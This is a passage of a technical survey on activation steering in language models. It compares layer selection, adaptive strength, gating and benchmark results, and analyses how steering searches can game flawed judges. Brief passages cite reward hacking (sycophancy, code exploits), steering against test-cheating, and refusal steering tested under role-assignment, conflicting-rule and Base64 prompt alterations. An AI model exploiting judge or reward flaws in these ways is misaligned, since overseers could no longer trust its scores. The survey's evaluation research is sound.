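TopoSteer chooses layers using only the contrasting examples. At each layer, the shift for a pair of examples is the activation with the behavior minus the activation without it. LayerNavigator, an earlier method, favors layers where the two groups are easy to separate and the shifts point in similar directions. TopoSteer instead puts the coordinates on a common scale, treats the shifts as points, and measures the total length of the shortest set of lines that connects them all. For points at (2, 0), (2, 1) and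 (2, 3), the length is 1 + 2 = 3. TopoSteer picks the layers with the greatest length.

This rule is surprising, because an average represents widely scattered shifts less well than similar ones. The evidence for it is also mixed. Nguyen and colleagues report that TopoSteer beat LayerNavigator in 10 of 15 comparisons when steering all the chosen layers at once, but this count uses the better of two TopoSteer versions in each comparison. The standard version won seven, lost seven and tied one. The largest gains were on Qwen2.5-3B. When steering one layer, the version that ignores the lengths of the shifts raised the average probability of the desired answer from 64.3% without steering to 71.8%, while LayerNavigator left it at 64.3%.

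A fixed layer may be the wrong choice for some prompts even if it is the best on average. Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026), in *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, steered two 8-billion-parameter models at three layers as the models answered yes-or-no personality questions. On questions with room for improvement, LayerNavigator's fixed layers made the desired answer less likely for three of the six traits on one model, Aya-Expanse-8B. A small network that picked layers based on each prompt achieved 93% of the best possible gain on Llama-3-8B and 65% on Aya. Training this network requires questions with known answers, which a one-sentence description doesn't supply. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) combines one tested layer for each trait with a second layer chosen for each prompt.

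Steering more layers also increases the total push. For one trait on Llama-3-8B, Nelwan and Wicaksono counted 30 severe losses of fluency with three layers, 261 with four and 624 with five. They therefore added layers one at a time and stopped when another brought little benefit. Compared with always using three layers, this cut the average rise in perplexity on Llama from 9.4 to 5.6. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a language model, and lower values usually mean more fluent text. The method also led to a net loss of about 14 correct answers out of 2,400 across both models. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) similarly controls strength through the number of layers, because the effect of its scaling factor leveled off almost immediately.

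### Staying within the target behavior's range

*In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) sets α separately for each token and layer. It is designed to steer as strongly as possible while keeping activations within the range that occurs when a model already shows the target behavior. The method has five steps.

1. Divide prompts by whether the model shows the behavior on them, record the last-token activations, and compute v as the difference in means.
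2. Keep only the main directions of variation, which together account for 40% of the variance. Then measure each activation's distance from the center of the target group, counting movement more heavily in directions where the group varies little.
3. Set a limit at the distance that includes 95% of the target group.
4. At each token, choose the largest α that keeps h + αv within the limit. If no value does, choose the one that comes closest.
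5. Steer only at layers where v separates the two groups with an F1 above 0.7.

For example, suppose an activation is a single number, the target group averages 10, the limit is 4 on either side of that average, and each unit of strength adds 1. An activation of 4 gets a strength of 10, and an activation of 12 gets a strength of 2, so both end at 14. The push is weaker when the activation already fits the behavior, but it still moves the activation to the far edge of the range.

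In tests of open-ended writing on six models, the method corrected more undesired answers than a fixed strength of 1 did, with an average score of 0.55 against 0.32. A score of 1 means steering corrected every undesired answer, and a negative score means it did net harm. Average perplexity was slightly worse, at 4.7 against 4.3.

Some of this advantage may come from stronger intervention rather than better timing. On Gemma-2-2B, the adaptive method's average strength across layers and tokens was two to four times the fixed method's on two of the three tasks. On the third, which involved refusals, the strengths were closer (0.12 and 0.08) and the two methods did about equally well. Across all six models, the fixed method nearly matched the adaptive one on that task and had lower perplexity.

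### Feedback from layer to layer

PID Steering, which Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, borrows a rule from industrial control systems. At each layer k, it measures the gap r(k) between the average activations for desired and undesired examples. In the version tested on toxicity, the measurement includes the effects of edits at earlier layers. The push at that layer is

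u(k) = K_p r(k) + K_i [r(0) + … + r(k−1)] + K_d [r(k) − r(k−1)].

The first term responds to the current gap, the second to gaps that persist across layers, and the third weakens the push when the gap is shrinking quickly. Suppose the gaps at three successive layers are 4, 3 and 2, and the three constants are 1, 0.1 and 0.05. The push at the third layer is 2 + 0.1 × (4 + 3) + 0.05 × (2 − 3) = 2.65. Ordinary difference-in-means steering uses only the first term, which would give 2. The paper proves, under some simplifying assumptions, that using the first term alone can leave part of the gap in place, no matter how many layers follow.

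PID Steering applies feedback only while building its vectors, using averages over training examples. The finished vectors are the same for every prompt, so the method doesn't adjust to an answer as the model writes it.

On Gemma-2-2B, the method cut the share of toxic continuations from 4.17% to 0.51% with the two extra terms and to 0.68% without them, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. The advantage was clearer on Llama-3-8B, where toxicity fell from 5.80% to 0.72% with the extra terms and to 1.21% without them. MMLU accuracy fell by 1.8 points on Gemma and 0.8 on Llama.

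### Gating individual dimensions

Ordinary steering changes every coordinate of an activation, including coordinates that have nothing to do with the behavior. Two earlier methods, CAST and DSAS, multiply the whole vector by a gate g(h) between 0 and 1, which depends on the current activation. CAST's gate is either on or off, while DSAS uses a trained classifier to set a value in between. Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, add two gates for each coordinate d:

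h'_d = h_d + α g(h) × s_d × q_d × v_d.

The first gate, s_d, is 1 if the coordinate reliably differs between desired and undesired examples, and 0 otherwise. It stays fixed after training. The second gate, q_d, is 1 only when the coordinate's current value is more likely under the undesired examples than under the desired ones. GAPS estimates these likelihoods by fitting a bell curve to the coordinate's values in each group.

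Suppose flattering answers have average activations of (6, 1, 5.2) and frank ones (2, 3, 5), so the vector toward frankness is v = (−4, 2, −0.2). The third coordinate differs too little to pass the first gate. If the two groups vary equally, the second gate opens when the first coordinate is above 4 or the second is below 2. The table shows v applied with α and g(h) both equal to 1.

| Answer | Original activation | Plain addition | With coordinate gates |
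|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | (7, 1, 6) | (3, 3, 5.8) | (3, 3, 6) |
| Already frank | (2, 3, 4) | (−2, 5, 3.8) | (2, 3, 4) |

Both methods bring the flattering answer close to the frank average on the coordinates that matter. But plain addition also pushes the frank answer far past that average, which could make it harsh or incoherent. The gates leave the frank answer unchanged.

Fereidouni and colleagues compared the lowest toxicity each method could reach without raising perplexity by more than 5% or lowering a measure of MMLU performance by more than 3%. On Gemma-3-4B, toxicity was 6.52% without steering, 3.52% with DSAS and 0.48% with DSAS plus GAPS. On Qwen-3-1.7B, it was 6.42%, 4.06% and 2.32%, respectively. Most of the improvement came from q_d, the gate that responds to the current activation.

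### Following the course of an answer

A gate that looks at one token at a time can't distinguish a brief lapse from a steady drift away from the target behavior. *Right Token, Right Time* compares two ways of choosing tokens when only a set fraction may be steered. Both measure how far each activation points along the steering direction. The simpler one, CFP, steers the least aligned tokens. The other, CLABS, also takes recent tokens into account:

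ē_t = 0.8ē_{t−1} + 0.2e_t

probability of steering = p₀ + e_t + 0.2ē_t, limited to between 0 and 1.

Here e_t is the shortfall from the desired alignment at token t, ē_t is a running average of recent shortfalls, and p₀ is a constant chosen to meet the budget. If a shortfall of 0.5 follows a run of zeros, the last two terms add 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.52 to the probability. If the shortfall stays at 0.5, they eventually add 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.6, so the history affects the probability much less than the current token does.

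With the smallest budgets, CFP and CLABS changed behavior two to three times as much as choosing tokens at random or by the model's uncertainty. Steering about half the tokens with CLABS gave 89% to 92% of the full effect when the target was fear or sadness. With half the tokens steered on Gemma-2-2B, toxicity fell by 0.12 with random timing, 0.21 using only the current shortfall, and 0.24 using both terms. Spacing out the edits also protected fluency. On everyday instructions, perplexity was 23.0 without steering, 41.2 with every token steered, and 23.9 with CLABS steering half of them.

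### When a gate misses a case

A gate protects good answers by withholding the edit, so a flattering answer that it misclassifies as frank stays flattering. In the example above, the gate would not edit an answer with activation (3.5, 2.5, 6). Such an answer might contain no compliments but leave out an obvious criticism, a kind of flattery that the original examples may not have covered. Plain addition would at least have shifted its activation in the intended direction.

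A badly designed gate can perform worse than a simpler one. Fereidouni and colleagues tried a rule that steers a coordinate whenever its value is typical of the undesired examples, without checking whether it is also typical of the desired ones. When they added this rule to DSAS to remove concepts from Gemma-3-4B's writing, 75.8% of the original concept score remained, compared with 68.0% for DSAS alone. Stricter layer selection can also weaken steering. When Vogels and colleagues raised the F1 cutoff above about 0.8, In-Distribution Steering became less effective on Gemma-2-2B because fewer layers qualified.

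By design, *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) weakens the edit on prompts that differ from its reference data and turns it off for the most unusual ones. This avoids unpredictable edits but leaves the model unsteered in situations nobody anticipated. The same tradeoff is adjustable in GAPS, which assumes that desired and undesired behavior are equally likely. Assuming instead that flattery is rare would leave more good answers unedited but miss more flattering ones.

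A gate's value depends on how many cases it catches and how much stronger it allows the steering to be. Suppose ungated steering corrects 80% of flattering answers at the highest strength that leaves other answers intact. If a gate allows stronger steering that corrects 95% of the flattering answers it catches, it must catch at least about 84% of them to match ungated steering. A catch rate measured on obvious flattery could easily overestimate the rate for subtle flattery.

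## How reliably the intervention does what was asked

A vector that raises the average score for a behavior can still be unreliable. It may fail on individual questions, damage other abilities, or work only with some sets of training examples.

### Inputs on which a vector backfires

Until 2024, most tests reported only average effects. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) measured effects on individual inputs in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They built difference-in-means vectors for 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, using two models that are now old, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. For each question, they took the model's raw score for the answer that shows the behavior and subtracted the score for the other answer. They measured this gap at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the results. A steep upward slope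 means the vector works well on that question, and a negative slope means it pushes the model away from the behavior.

Suppose that at strengths of −1, 0 and 1, the gap is 0, 1 and 2 for one question and 1, 0.5 and 0 for another. The slopes are 1 and −0.5, which average 0.25. That average makes the vector look mildly effective, even though it pushes the second answer the wrong way. In several of the 40 sets, almost half the questions had negative slopes.

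Part of the reason was a trivial bias in many vectors, which worked much better when the target answer was one particular letter or word. This happened even though the target was "A" as often as "B", and "Yes" as often as "No", in the training examples. The favored answer differed between sets. The bias explained a large share of the variation in some sets but left most of it unexplained in others.

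The same researchers also added instructions to the prompt that encouraged or discouraged the behavior. Vectors that worked on the original prompts usually still worked, though less well on average. They transferred somewhat better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. This is a drawback because people usually steer a model toward behavior it doesn't normally show.

A vector can also have the opposite of its intended effect across inputs as a whole. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, found such vectors for attention heads, the separate units that make up a layer's attention part, in three newer models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. Some of these vectors separated texts with a concept from texts without it very well, but adding them consistently made the concept rarer in the model's output. This is a problem for inference-time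 intervention, an older method that chooses which heads to steer by how well their vectors separate the examples.

Their remedy is to add the vector, check how later heads that also detect the concept respond, and reverse the vector's sign if those heads respond as though the concept were absent. This doesn't require generating or judging any text, and it improved inference-time intervention in 27 of 30 experiments, by 0.9% to 138%. It can't repair a vector that helps on half the questions and backfires on the other half, because reversing the sign only changes which half it helps.

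### Fifty behaviors in free-form text

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) tested steering on open-ended text, which is very different from choosing between "A" and "B". They steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviors, using vectors made in much the same way as persona vectors. GPT-4.1 scored how strongly the answers showed each behavior, from 0 to 100. For the prompting baseline, they just told the same model to be the persona.

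| Type of behavior | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behavior, such as sycophancy | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can adjust a model's dispositions but can't supply knowledge about a person. But the model already has that knowledge, since a one-line prompt brings it out. The problem is more likely that playing Marie Curie requires different facts at different points in an answer, while a fixed vector pushes the same way throughout. The division between dispositions and knowledge may also be less sharp than the table suggests. When they varied the steering strength, stock characters and formatting habits peaked highest, and personality traits peaked lower.

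Despite the near tie on traits, steering produced much less relevant and coherent responses than prompting. Relevance to the question averaged 44.0 with steering, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two prompted models, and coherence averaged 49.3, compared with about 88. Excessive steering strength may explain some of this gap, since the averages cover all trials, including those at strengths up to 20.

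In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered the topic, sentiment, readability and toxicity of summaries written by thirteen models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Steering worked for topic, sentiment and readability, but toxicity appeared only at strengths that also ruined the text. At strengths above about 2, models first invented facts that suited the target, such as happy events that were not in the article, and then began to repeat words associated with it. The invented facts are more worrying because the summary still reads well.

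Prompting hardly affected the quality of the summaries. It gave weaker control than steering on small models but about equal control on large ones. Using both together worked best. On Gemma 3 12B, steering at a strength of 0.5 with a prompt shifted sentiment as far as steering alone did at 1.5. High strengths still damaged the text, so the benefit comes from needing less steering.

### Predicting whether a vector will work

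It would save effort to know from the training examples alone whether a vector will work. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested several predictors on 38 sets of multiple-choice questions and six models. The best was a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖² / (V₊ + V₋)

Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the average activations of the two groups of examples, and V₊ and V₋ are the groups' variances, summed over all coordinates. If the averages are 2 apart and the variances add up to 4, the ratio is 2²/4 = 1. Doubling the spread of both groups quadruples the variances and lowers the ratio to 0.25. The ratio correlated at 0.76 with how strongly the vector moved the model's answers.

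Some of that correlation could be automatic, because a longer vector has a higher ratio and also changes the activations more at a given multiplier. But a second measure, based only on how closely individual pairs of examples align with the vector's direction and not on its length, predicted nearly as well.

Bas and Novak found almost no relationship between separation and success across their 50 behaviors (a correlation of −0.045). Their measure didn't account for spread, and they judged free-form answers at a single layer, so the two results don't directly conflict. The ratio looks useful for multiple-choice tests, but we have little reason yet to trust it for written answers.

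Another option is to screen behaviors on a small model first. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) uses a measure called linear accessibility, which is high when a concept's representation lines up with the model's output. Scores from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model predicted which concepts would steer well in an 8-billion-parameter Llama, with a rank correlation of 0.85. Tan and Chanin's group had also found that behaviors that steered well in one of their models tended to steer well in the other.

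### SteerScope's comparison with prompting

SteerScope, which Yang and colleagues released in October 2026, is the broadest comparison so far. It covers 23 methods, of which 19 edit activations, two use prompts and two fine-tune the model. The comparison uses Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 SAE feature labels as the concepts.

SteerScope has 15 metrics. One is the familiar concept rating from 0 to 2. Eleven measure side effects on relevance, fluency, knowledge, math, language understanding, following detailed instructions, truthfulness, two kinds of social bias, and two kinds of mistake about which requests to refuse. The other three measure how well the effect carries over to other languages and how much it depends on the training data.

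To combine the side effects, Yang and colleagues divide each loss by the metric's full range and take the average:

combined side effect = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d₁₁) / 11

For example, if fluency falls from 1.9 to 1.5 on its two-point scale, d is 0.2. If accuracy on a knowledge test falls from 70% to 60%, d is 0.1. If nothing else changes, the combined side effect is 0.3/11, or about 0.03. Improvements count as negative losses.

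No activation method, at any strength on either model, expressed the concept more strongly than prompt steering without a larger combined side effect. Prompt steering here works the same way as AxBench's prompting baseline. The strongest activation method was all-layer PSR, which imitates a prompt's effect. It raised the concept rating by 1.30 points on the 9B model, with a combined side effect of 0.12, and by 1.20 points on the 2B model, with a combined side effect of 0.11.

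Weighting eleven metrics equally is arbitrary, so Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a million random sets of weights. Prompting remained unbeaten in more than 99.8% of them on both models. When they concentrated the weight on a few metrics, that share fell to 89% on the 2B model and 92% on the 9B model. Someone who cares about only one or two abilities might therefore find an activation method that does better than prompting.

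This result doesn't mean prompting is best at every strength of effect. All-layer PSR can push a concept further than the standard prompt does, and its strength is adjustable. A blunter prompt can also push a concept further than the standard one. In a separate English test on the 9B model, a fixed instruction to include the concept even where it made no sense raised the concept rating about as much as all-layer PSR did (1.45 versus 1.41), but lowered the relevance rating more (0.51 versus 0.20).

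Trained methods usually had better trade-offs than untrained ones. In the English test on the 2B model, eight of the eleven trained methods raised the AxBench-style score by more than 0.1, but only one of the eight untrained methods did, difference in means. The other three trained methods all train a classifier to separate activations, whereas most of the successful ones learn from the text that the steered model should write. This suggests that the gains come from feedback from the output rather than from training itself. The pattern is less clear on the 9B model, where a single vector trained with the plain loss raised the score by only 0.06.

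Side effects can be helpful. Weak steering toward some concepts slightly improved scores on MMLU, the broad exam, and reversing the vector removed the improvement or pushed scores below the unsteered level. The effect of a random disturbance wouldn't depend on the vector's sign, so some concept vectors probably overlap with directions the model uses to answer exam questions.

### Why the AxBench scores look better

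All-layer PSR beats prompting on AxBench, and SteerScope reproduces that result. The table shows how much each method raised the AxBench-style score in English, and how much of that gain remained, on average, in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish.

| Method | 2B, English gain | 2B, gain kept | 9B, English gain | 9B, gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt steering | 0.844 | 100% | 1.028 | 95% |
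| All-layer PSR | 0.947 | 92% | 1.180 | 96% |
| LoRA | 0.798 | 92% | 0.690 | 94% |
| RePS | 0.633 | 57% | 0.879 | 76% |
| FLAS | 0.615 | 43% | 0.854 | 70% |
| HyperSteer | 0.584 | 57% | 0.913 | 76% |
| Difference in means | 0.219 | 46% | 0.346 | 88% |

The two results are compatible because AxBench measures only two of SteerScope's eleven side effects, relevance and fluency, so harm to math or truthfulness doesn't affect its score. It also uses a harmonic mean, which gives 0 to any answer that lacks the concept. If steering adds the concept but lowers relevance by a point, an answer's ratings for concept, relevance and fluency can go from 0, 2 and 2 to 2, 1 and 2, which raises its score from 0 to 1.5. All-layer PSR has roughly this effect on the 2B model. It raised the concept rating by 1.31, compared with 0.96 for prompting, and lowered relevance by 0.48, compared with 0.11.

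SteerScope's results for FLAS are harder to reconcile with earlier ones. Jin and colleagues found that FLAS performed much better than prompting on the 2B model, but in SteerScope it performed much worse. One likely reason is that SteerScope trained it on only 500 descriptions, when it needs thousands. SteerScope also tests the networks on concepts from their training data, so its results don't show how reliably they handle a new description.

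### Prompts in other languages

The concepts and training responses were in English, so results in the other four languages show whether an effect persists when the user's prompt is not in English. Prompting kept all of its gain on the 2B model, while HyperSteer kept 57% and FLAS 43%.

These two losses have different causes. HyperSteer included the concept just as often in the other languages, but the harm to relevance more than doubled (from 0.34 to 0.72) and the harm to fluency nearly tripled (from 0.16 to 0.45). With FLAS, the gain in the concept itself fell from 1.06 to 0.47. Most methods were like HyperSteer, in that the concept carried over well but the answers became less relevant to the question.

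The gap narrowed on the 9B model, where all-layer PSR kept slightly more of its gain than prompting did. A larger model may represent the same concept more similarly across languages, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

### Fixing the strength before the test

SteerScope tries many strengths and picks the best. A company using a vector in a product would have to choose a strength in advance and keep it even when users wrote unexpected prompts. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests this situation with multiple-choice questions. It fixes a strength chosen on separate data, then applies three pass-or-fail checks.

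1. On ordinary prompts, the average probability of the target answer must reach 0.70 and rise by at least 0.15. Accuracy must also improve by 5 points, and the results mustn't vary too much.
2. Accuracy on general tests must fall by no more than 2 points.
3. Under the worst of several altered prompts, the target answer must keep at least 80% of its probability. The alterations include assigning the model a role, adding a conflicting rule, relabeling the options as 1 and 2, and encoding the question in Base64, a scheme that turns text into a string of letters and digits.

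The main results are for refusal, tested on four models with two kinds of vector: the difference in means and the direction from a linear classifier. All eight combinations failed the first check. On the second check, the difference in means passed on all four models and the classifier's direction failed on all four. The classifier's direction also lowered general accuracy on Llama-2-7B-Chat by 11 points.

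Steering can fail the first check and still have an effect. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, difference in means raised the probability of the target answer from 0.65 to 0.77, an increase of 0.12 when the check requires 0.15. On Gemma-7B, it raised the probability from 0.42 to 0.58, which was a large enough increase, but the final probability was below the required 0.70.

The third check has a more serious flaw. With Base64 prompts, the target answer's probability fell to about 0.5 on every model, the same as guessing between two options, probably because the models couldn't read the question. A model that guesses on Base64 can't pass both the first and third checks, because 0.5 is only 71% of 0.70. Difference in means on Gemma-7B was the only combination that passed the third check, partly because its original probability was only 0.58, so the drop to about 0.5 was small.

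Changing the option labels or assigning a role changed the refusal results for difference in means only slightly on most models, and sometimes raised them. Adding a conflicting rule lowered the target answer's probability on three of the four models, and on Llama-2-7B-Chat it fell from 0.77 to 0.63, just below the level without steering. The score doesn't account for how the same rule affects an unsteered model, so it's unclear whether the rule weakened the steering or just outweighed it.

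### How much the examples matter

HyperSteer, like difference in means, keeps much of its effect with few examples, perhaps because its network learns from all the concepts together. When Ding and colleagues built a difference-in-means vector for refusal from a tenth of the examples, the target answer's probability stayed within 0.03 of its original value on all four models.

More examples seem to matter when the steering is strong. For a "vegan" persona, Bas and Novak found that vectors built from small sets of examples worked best at low strengths, while vectors from larger sets kept improving as the strength rose. A plausible reason is that a vector built from few examples contains more random error, which is multiplied by the steering strength.

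The choice of examples also affects the results. Yang and colleagues drew five different sets of 24 examples for each concept and rebuilt every intervention from each set. These are the average gains in the AxBench-style score on the 2B model, with the standard deviation across sets.

| Method | Average gain | Variation between sets |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt steering | 0.785 | 0 |
| All-layer PSR | 0.628 | 0.119 |
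| HyperSteer | 0.251 | 0.092 |
| RePS | 0.202 | 0.080 |
| Difference in means | 0.027 | 0.039 |

With so few examples, all-layer PSR no longer beats prompting, and it scores lower on the 9B model too (0.914 against 1.062). Difference in means varies least of the four activation methods, but its variation is larger than its average gain, so the choice of examples could easily decide whether it helps for a given concept. Prompting shows no variation because it uses no examples, but its results may depend on how the instruction is worded, which this test didn't vary.

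### Larger models and broader behaviors

Most of this evidence comes from models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, and SteerScope's comes from two models of one family. Braun and colleagues tested models of up to 70 billion parameters and found that steering reduced summary quality less in larger models, so side effects should shrink with size. But prompting improved even more with size than steering did, so the gap between them could widen.

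SteerScope's concepts also make some side effects hard to avoid. Mentioning rental equipment in an answer about astronomy nearly always makes the answer less relevant, however good the vector is. A frank answer can stay on topic, so "be less flattering" might reduce relevance less than these results suggest. It could have worse side effects of other kinds, because a general disposition affects many more decisions than a topic does. For example, a vector against flattery might also make the model less willing to agree with users who are right, and none of SteerScope's eleven side-effect metrics directly measures that.

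## When an intervention meets the measure but misses the intent

A judge that checks only for disagreement would give a top score to a vector that made a model contradict everyone. This is specification gaming, which means scoring well on a measure without achieving the intended goal.

The best-known example of this problem is reward hacking, in which a model learns during training to exploit flaws in its reward. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) lists longer answers, sycophancy and code exploits among its forms. Steering can go wrong in a similar way even though the model isn't learning anything. Someone tries many vectors, features or strengths and keeps the one that a judge rates highest. This search may pick a candidate that scores well for the wrong reason, even if the model has no goal of its own and no information about the judge.

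Luck can also inflate the best score. In their AxBench tests, Xenos and colleagues tried strengths from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and reported the best result for each concept. If all 11 strengths were equally good and each measured score had an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the best score would be about 0.16 too high on average. Scoring the chosen strength on new questions, as the original AxBench procedure does, removes this inflation, but it doesn't help when the judge makes the same mistake on every question.

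### Four places where the intent can get lost

The description may leave out something important, and some descriptions can't even separate success from failure. When Xenos and colleagues chose AxBench concepts for a study with human raters, they excluded punctuation and function words (such as "of" and "the") because successful steering toward these looks the same as broken text.

Examples generated from a description reflect one reading of it and add accidental features, such as length or topic. Judges can influence this step too. Meek and colleagues trained vectors against cheating on coding tests. They used a language model to label the cheating passages, then a second round of judging to clean up the labels. Any mistake about what counts as cheating that survived both rounds would have affected the vectors.

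The training or selection objective also differs from the request. The plain loss favors vectors that reproduce the sample responses, attribution favors features with a large effect on one chosen number, and a search over strengths favors whatever the judge rates highest.

The final score may not reflect errors made in earlier steps, especially if the judge and the generator rely on the same text, as they do in the persona-vectors pipeline and in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*.

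For example, a teacher who wants honest feedback on student essays might ask for a model that is "less flattering". The description doesn't mention accuracy. The generator makes all its frank answers critical, because critical answers contrast best with the flattering ones. Training on those answers makes criticism more likely for every essay, good or bad. The judge scores answers on whether they avoid flattery, so a harsh review of an excellent essay gets full marks. Each step looks reasonable by itself, but the teacher ends up with a model no more honest than before.

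### Two different failures that both score 1.5

An AxBench score doesn't always show which of its three ratings was low. Ratings of 2, 1 and 2 for concept, instruction and fluency give 3 / (1/2 + 1/1 + 1/2) = 1.5, and so do ratings of 1, 2 and 2. The first set describes an answer that shows the concept fully but partly ignores the user's instruction, while the second describes one that follows the instruction but barely shows the concept.

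Jafari and colleagues give an example in which a model steered toward scientific terms about research findings was asked what different drawers to have for clothes. The answer cites "recent studies" on drawer design and "optimal apparel access", but the printed passage names no kind of drawer. A human rater gave it 2 for concept, 1 for instruction and 2 for fluency, for a harmonic mean of 1.5. GPT-4o-mini gave it the highest possible score, 2, on all three.

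In the other example, Xenos and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B toward "references to accountability and consequences for actions". The user asked about a year's profits and gave quarterly shares of 90%, 92%, 81% and 88%, which add up to an impossible 351%. With their method, the model said the figures were about "the accountability of each quarter's actions". The judge rated this 1, 2 and 2. With a difference-in-means vector, the model began to check whether the shares added up, but it scored 0 because it didn't mention accountability. The user would probably have preferred this second answer. The accountability explanation got full marks for instruction because the rubric covers only whether the answer is on topic, not whether it is correct or informative.

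Which kind of 1.5 score is better depends on the purpose. Someone who needs a warning in every answer might accept a loss of relevance that someone who wants a slightly warmer tone would not. Reporting the three ratings separately lets readers see which kind of 1.5 an intervention received.

*Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) defends the harmonic mean as a stricter test than a classifier that checks only for the concept, because it heavily penalizes methods that force a concept into incoherent text. The penalty is heavy when a rating falls to zero, but smaller drops lower the score much less. Suppose weak steering gives half the answers ratings of 0, 2 and 2 for concept, relevance and fluency, and the other half 1, 2 and 2, for an average score of 0.75. Strong steering gives every answer 2, 1 and 1, for a score of 1.2. A search for the highest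 score would select the strong setting, although every answer is now awkward and only loosely related to the question.

*When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* combines concept and coherence scores with an arithmetic mean, which is even more lenient. On its 100-point scales, a concept score of 100 and a coherence score of 40 average to 70, the same as scoring 70 on both.

### Setting a minimum for quality

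In October 2026, Xenos and colleagues tested how much of steering's benefit on AxBench remains under a stricter standard. They allowed only steering strengths at which the judge's fluency and instruction ratings both reached a minimum, then took the best remaining score for each concept. Each column of the table covers only concepts on which every method could meet the minimum. The figures are each method's gain in AxBench score over the unsteered level, averaged over three models.

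| Method | No minimum | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their method (CCS) | 404% | 368% | 303% | 184% |
| Linear-AcT | 198% | 182% | 162% | 138% |
| Difference in means | 143% | 129% | 101% | 67% |
| SEA | 35% | 35% | 34% | 32% |
| Concepts compared | 50 | 50 | 50 | 32 |

The unsteered models score only about 0.16, so a rise of 404% brings the score to about 0.8. CCS, which filters out directions that other concepts share, had the strongest effect and lost the most, falling 220 percentage points from the first column to the last. SEA, which barely changes the text, lost three points. So part of the strong methods' original scores came from less fluent or less relevant answers.

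CCS also started with the largest gain. It and difference in means each lost slightly more than half of their gain, and CCS stayed ahead at every minimum. The last column is harder to interpret because 18 concepts had dropped out. With a minimum of 1.7, no concept was left on which every method qualified.

A strong effect doesn't always have this drawback. In a test of steering toward emotions, raising the minimum from 75 to 90 out of 100 reduced the gain from difference in means by 94 points. CCS had a larger gain, which fell by only 64 points.

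It makes sense to add a quality threshold to a search over strengths, but the threshold relies on the same judge. If GPT-4o-mini did the rating, the answer about drawers would pass any threshold.

### Text that judges wrongly accept

Judges sometimes give credit for words only loosely related to the behavior. Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered a small Gemma 3 model toward "evil" and had a larger one judge the results. At low steering strengths, measured evil rose because the judge wrongly counted outputs with words such as "cold" or "sad" as evil. They rewrote the judge's instructions to fix this. They expect that using graded scores instead of yes-or-no labels wouldn't fully solve the problem, because weakly related words could still earn partial credit.

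Broken text can get a good behavior score. In *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026), a user asks whether Gemma-2-9B would accept a change to its writing style. At a steering strength of 2, the model agrees in fluent prose and gets the maximum of +5 for corrigibility, or willingness to let people change it. At a strength of 10, its answer is broken and gets 0 for fluency, but still gets +3 for corrigibility. The study therefore filters its results by fluency.

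A judge may also give full credit for a very narrow result when the concept is broad. If the description is "animals", an AxBench-style judge accepts any animal, so a vector that makes a model talk only about dogs would pass. *MAxBench* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) also measures how much of a concept the steered outputs cover. Methods that could use several directions covered more of the concept than methods limited to one.

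A measure can also miss the intent in longer conversations. Xenos and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B through 20-turn conversations and counted replies that showed the concept and were at least somewhat fluent. Near the end, 80% of replies passed with CCS and 71% with prompting. But they didn't rate relevance after the first turn, because later questions only made sense in context. A later reply could pass while ignoring the user's question.

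These examples demonstrate flaws in measurement. Most don't show a search exploiting those flaws, but a search could find them. The clearest keyword failure from a complete tool is Auto Steer's "creative" story, which repeated words about ideas.

### Large effects that are less selective

Optimizing for a large effect can bring in other effects. *From Isolation to Entanglement* tested this with sentences that had four labels: active or passive voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. The researchers steered with the top feature for each concept and measured changes with a probe on the model's last layer. They defined

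selectivity = size of the change in the target concept / total size of the changes in unrelated concepts.

When features were chosen by how well their activity matched the concept, average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the model and the SAE. The target therefore changed less than the other labels combined. There were seven to nine other labels, so even at a selectivity of 0.25, the typical unrelated label changed only about half as much as the target.

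Features chosen by gradient attribution generally moved the probe much more but were slightly less selective, probably because attribution doesn't penalize effects on anything other than the target. Suppose one feature changes the target by 3 and unrelated concepts by a total of 3, while another changes the target by 2 and unrelated concepts by a total of 1. Attribution would rank the first higher, although the second is twice as selective.

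A ranking should therefore include effects on other behaviors, though attribution keeps its advantages, since the loss was slight and a more effective feature may need less strength. In the same experiments, standard measures of whether features respond to separate concepts didn't predict selective steering. Only steering with a feature and measuring several concepts revealed the side effects.

### How far judges agree

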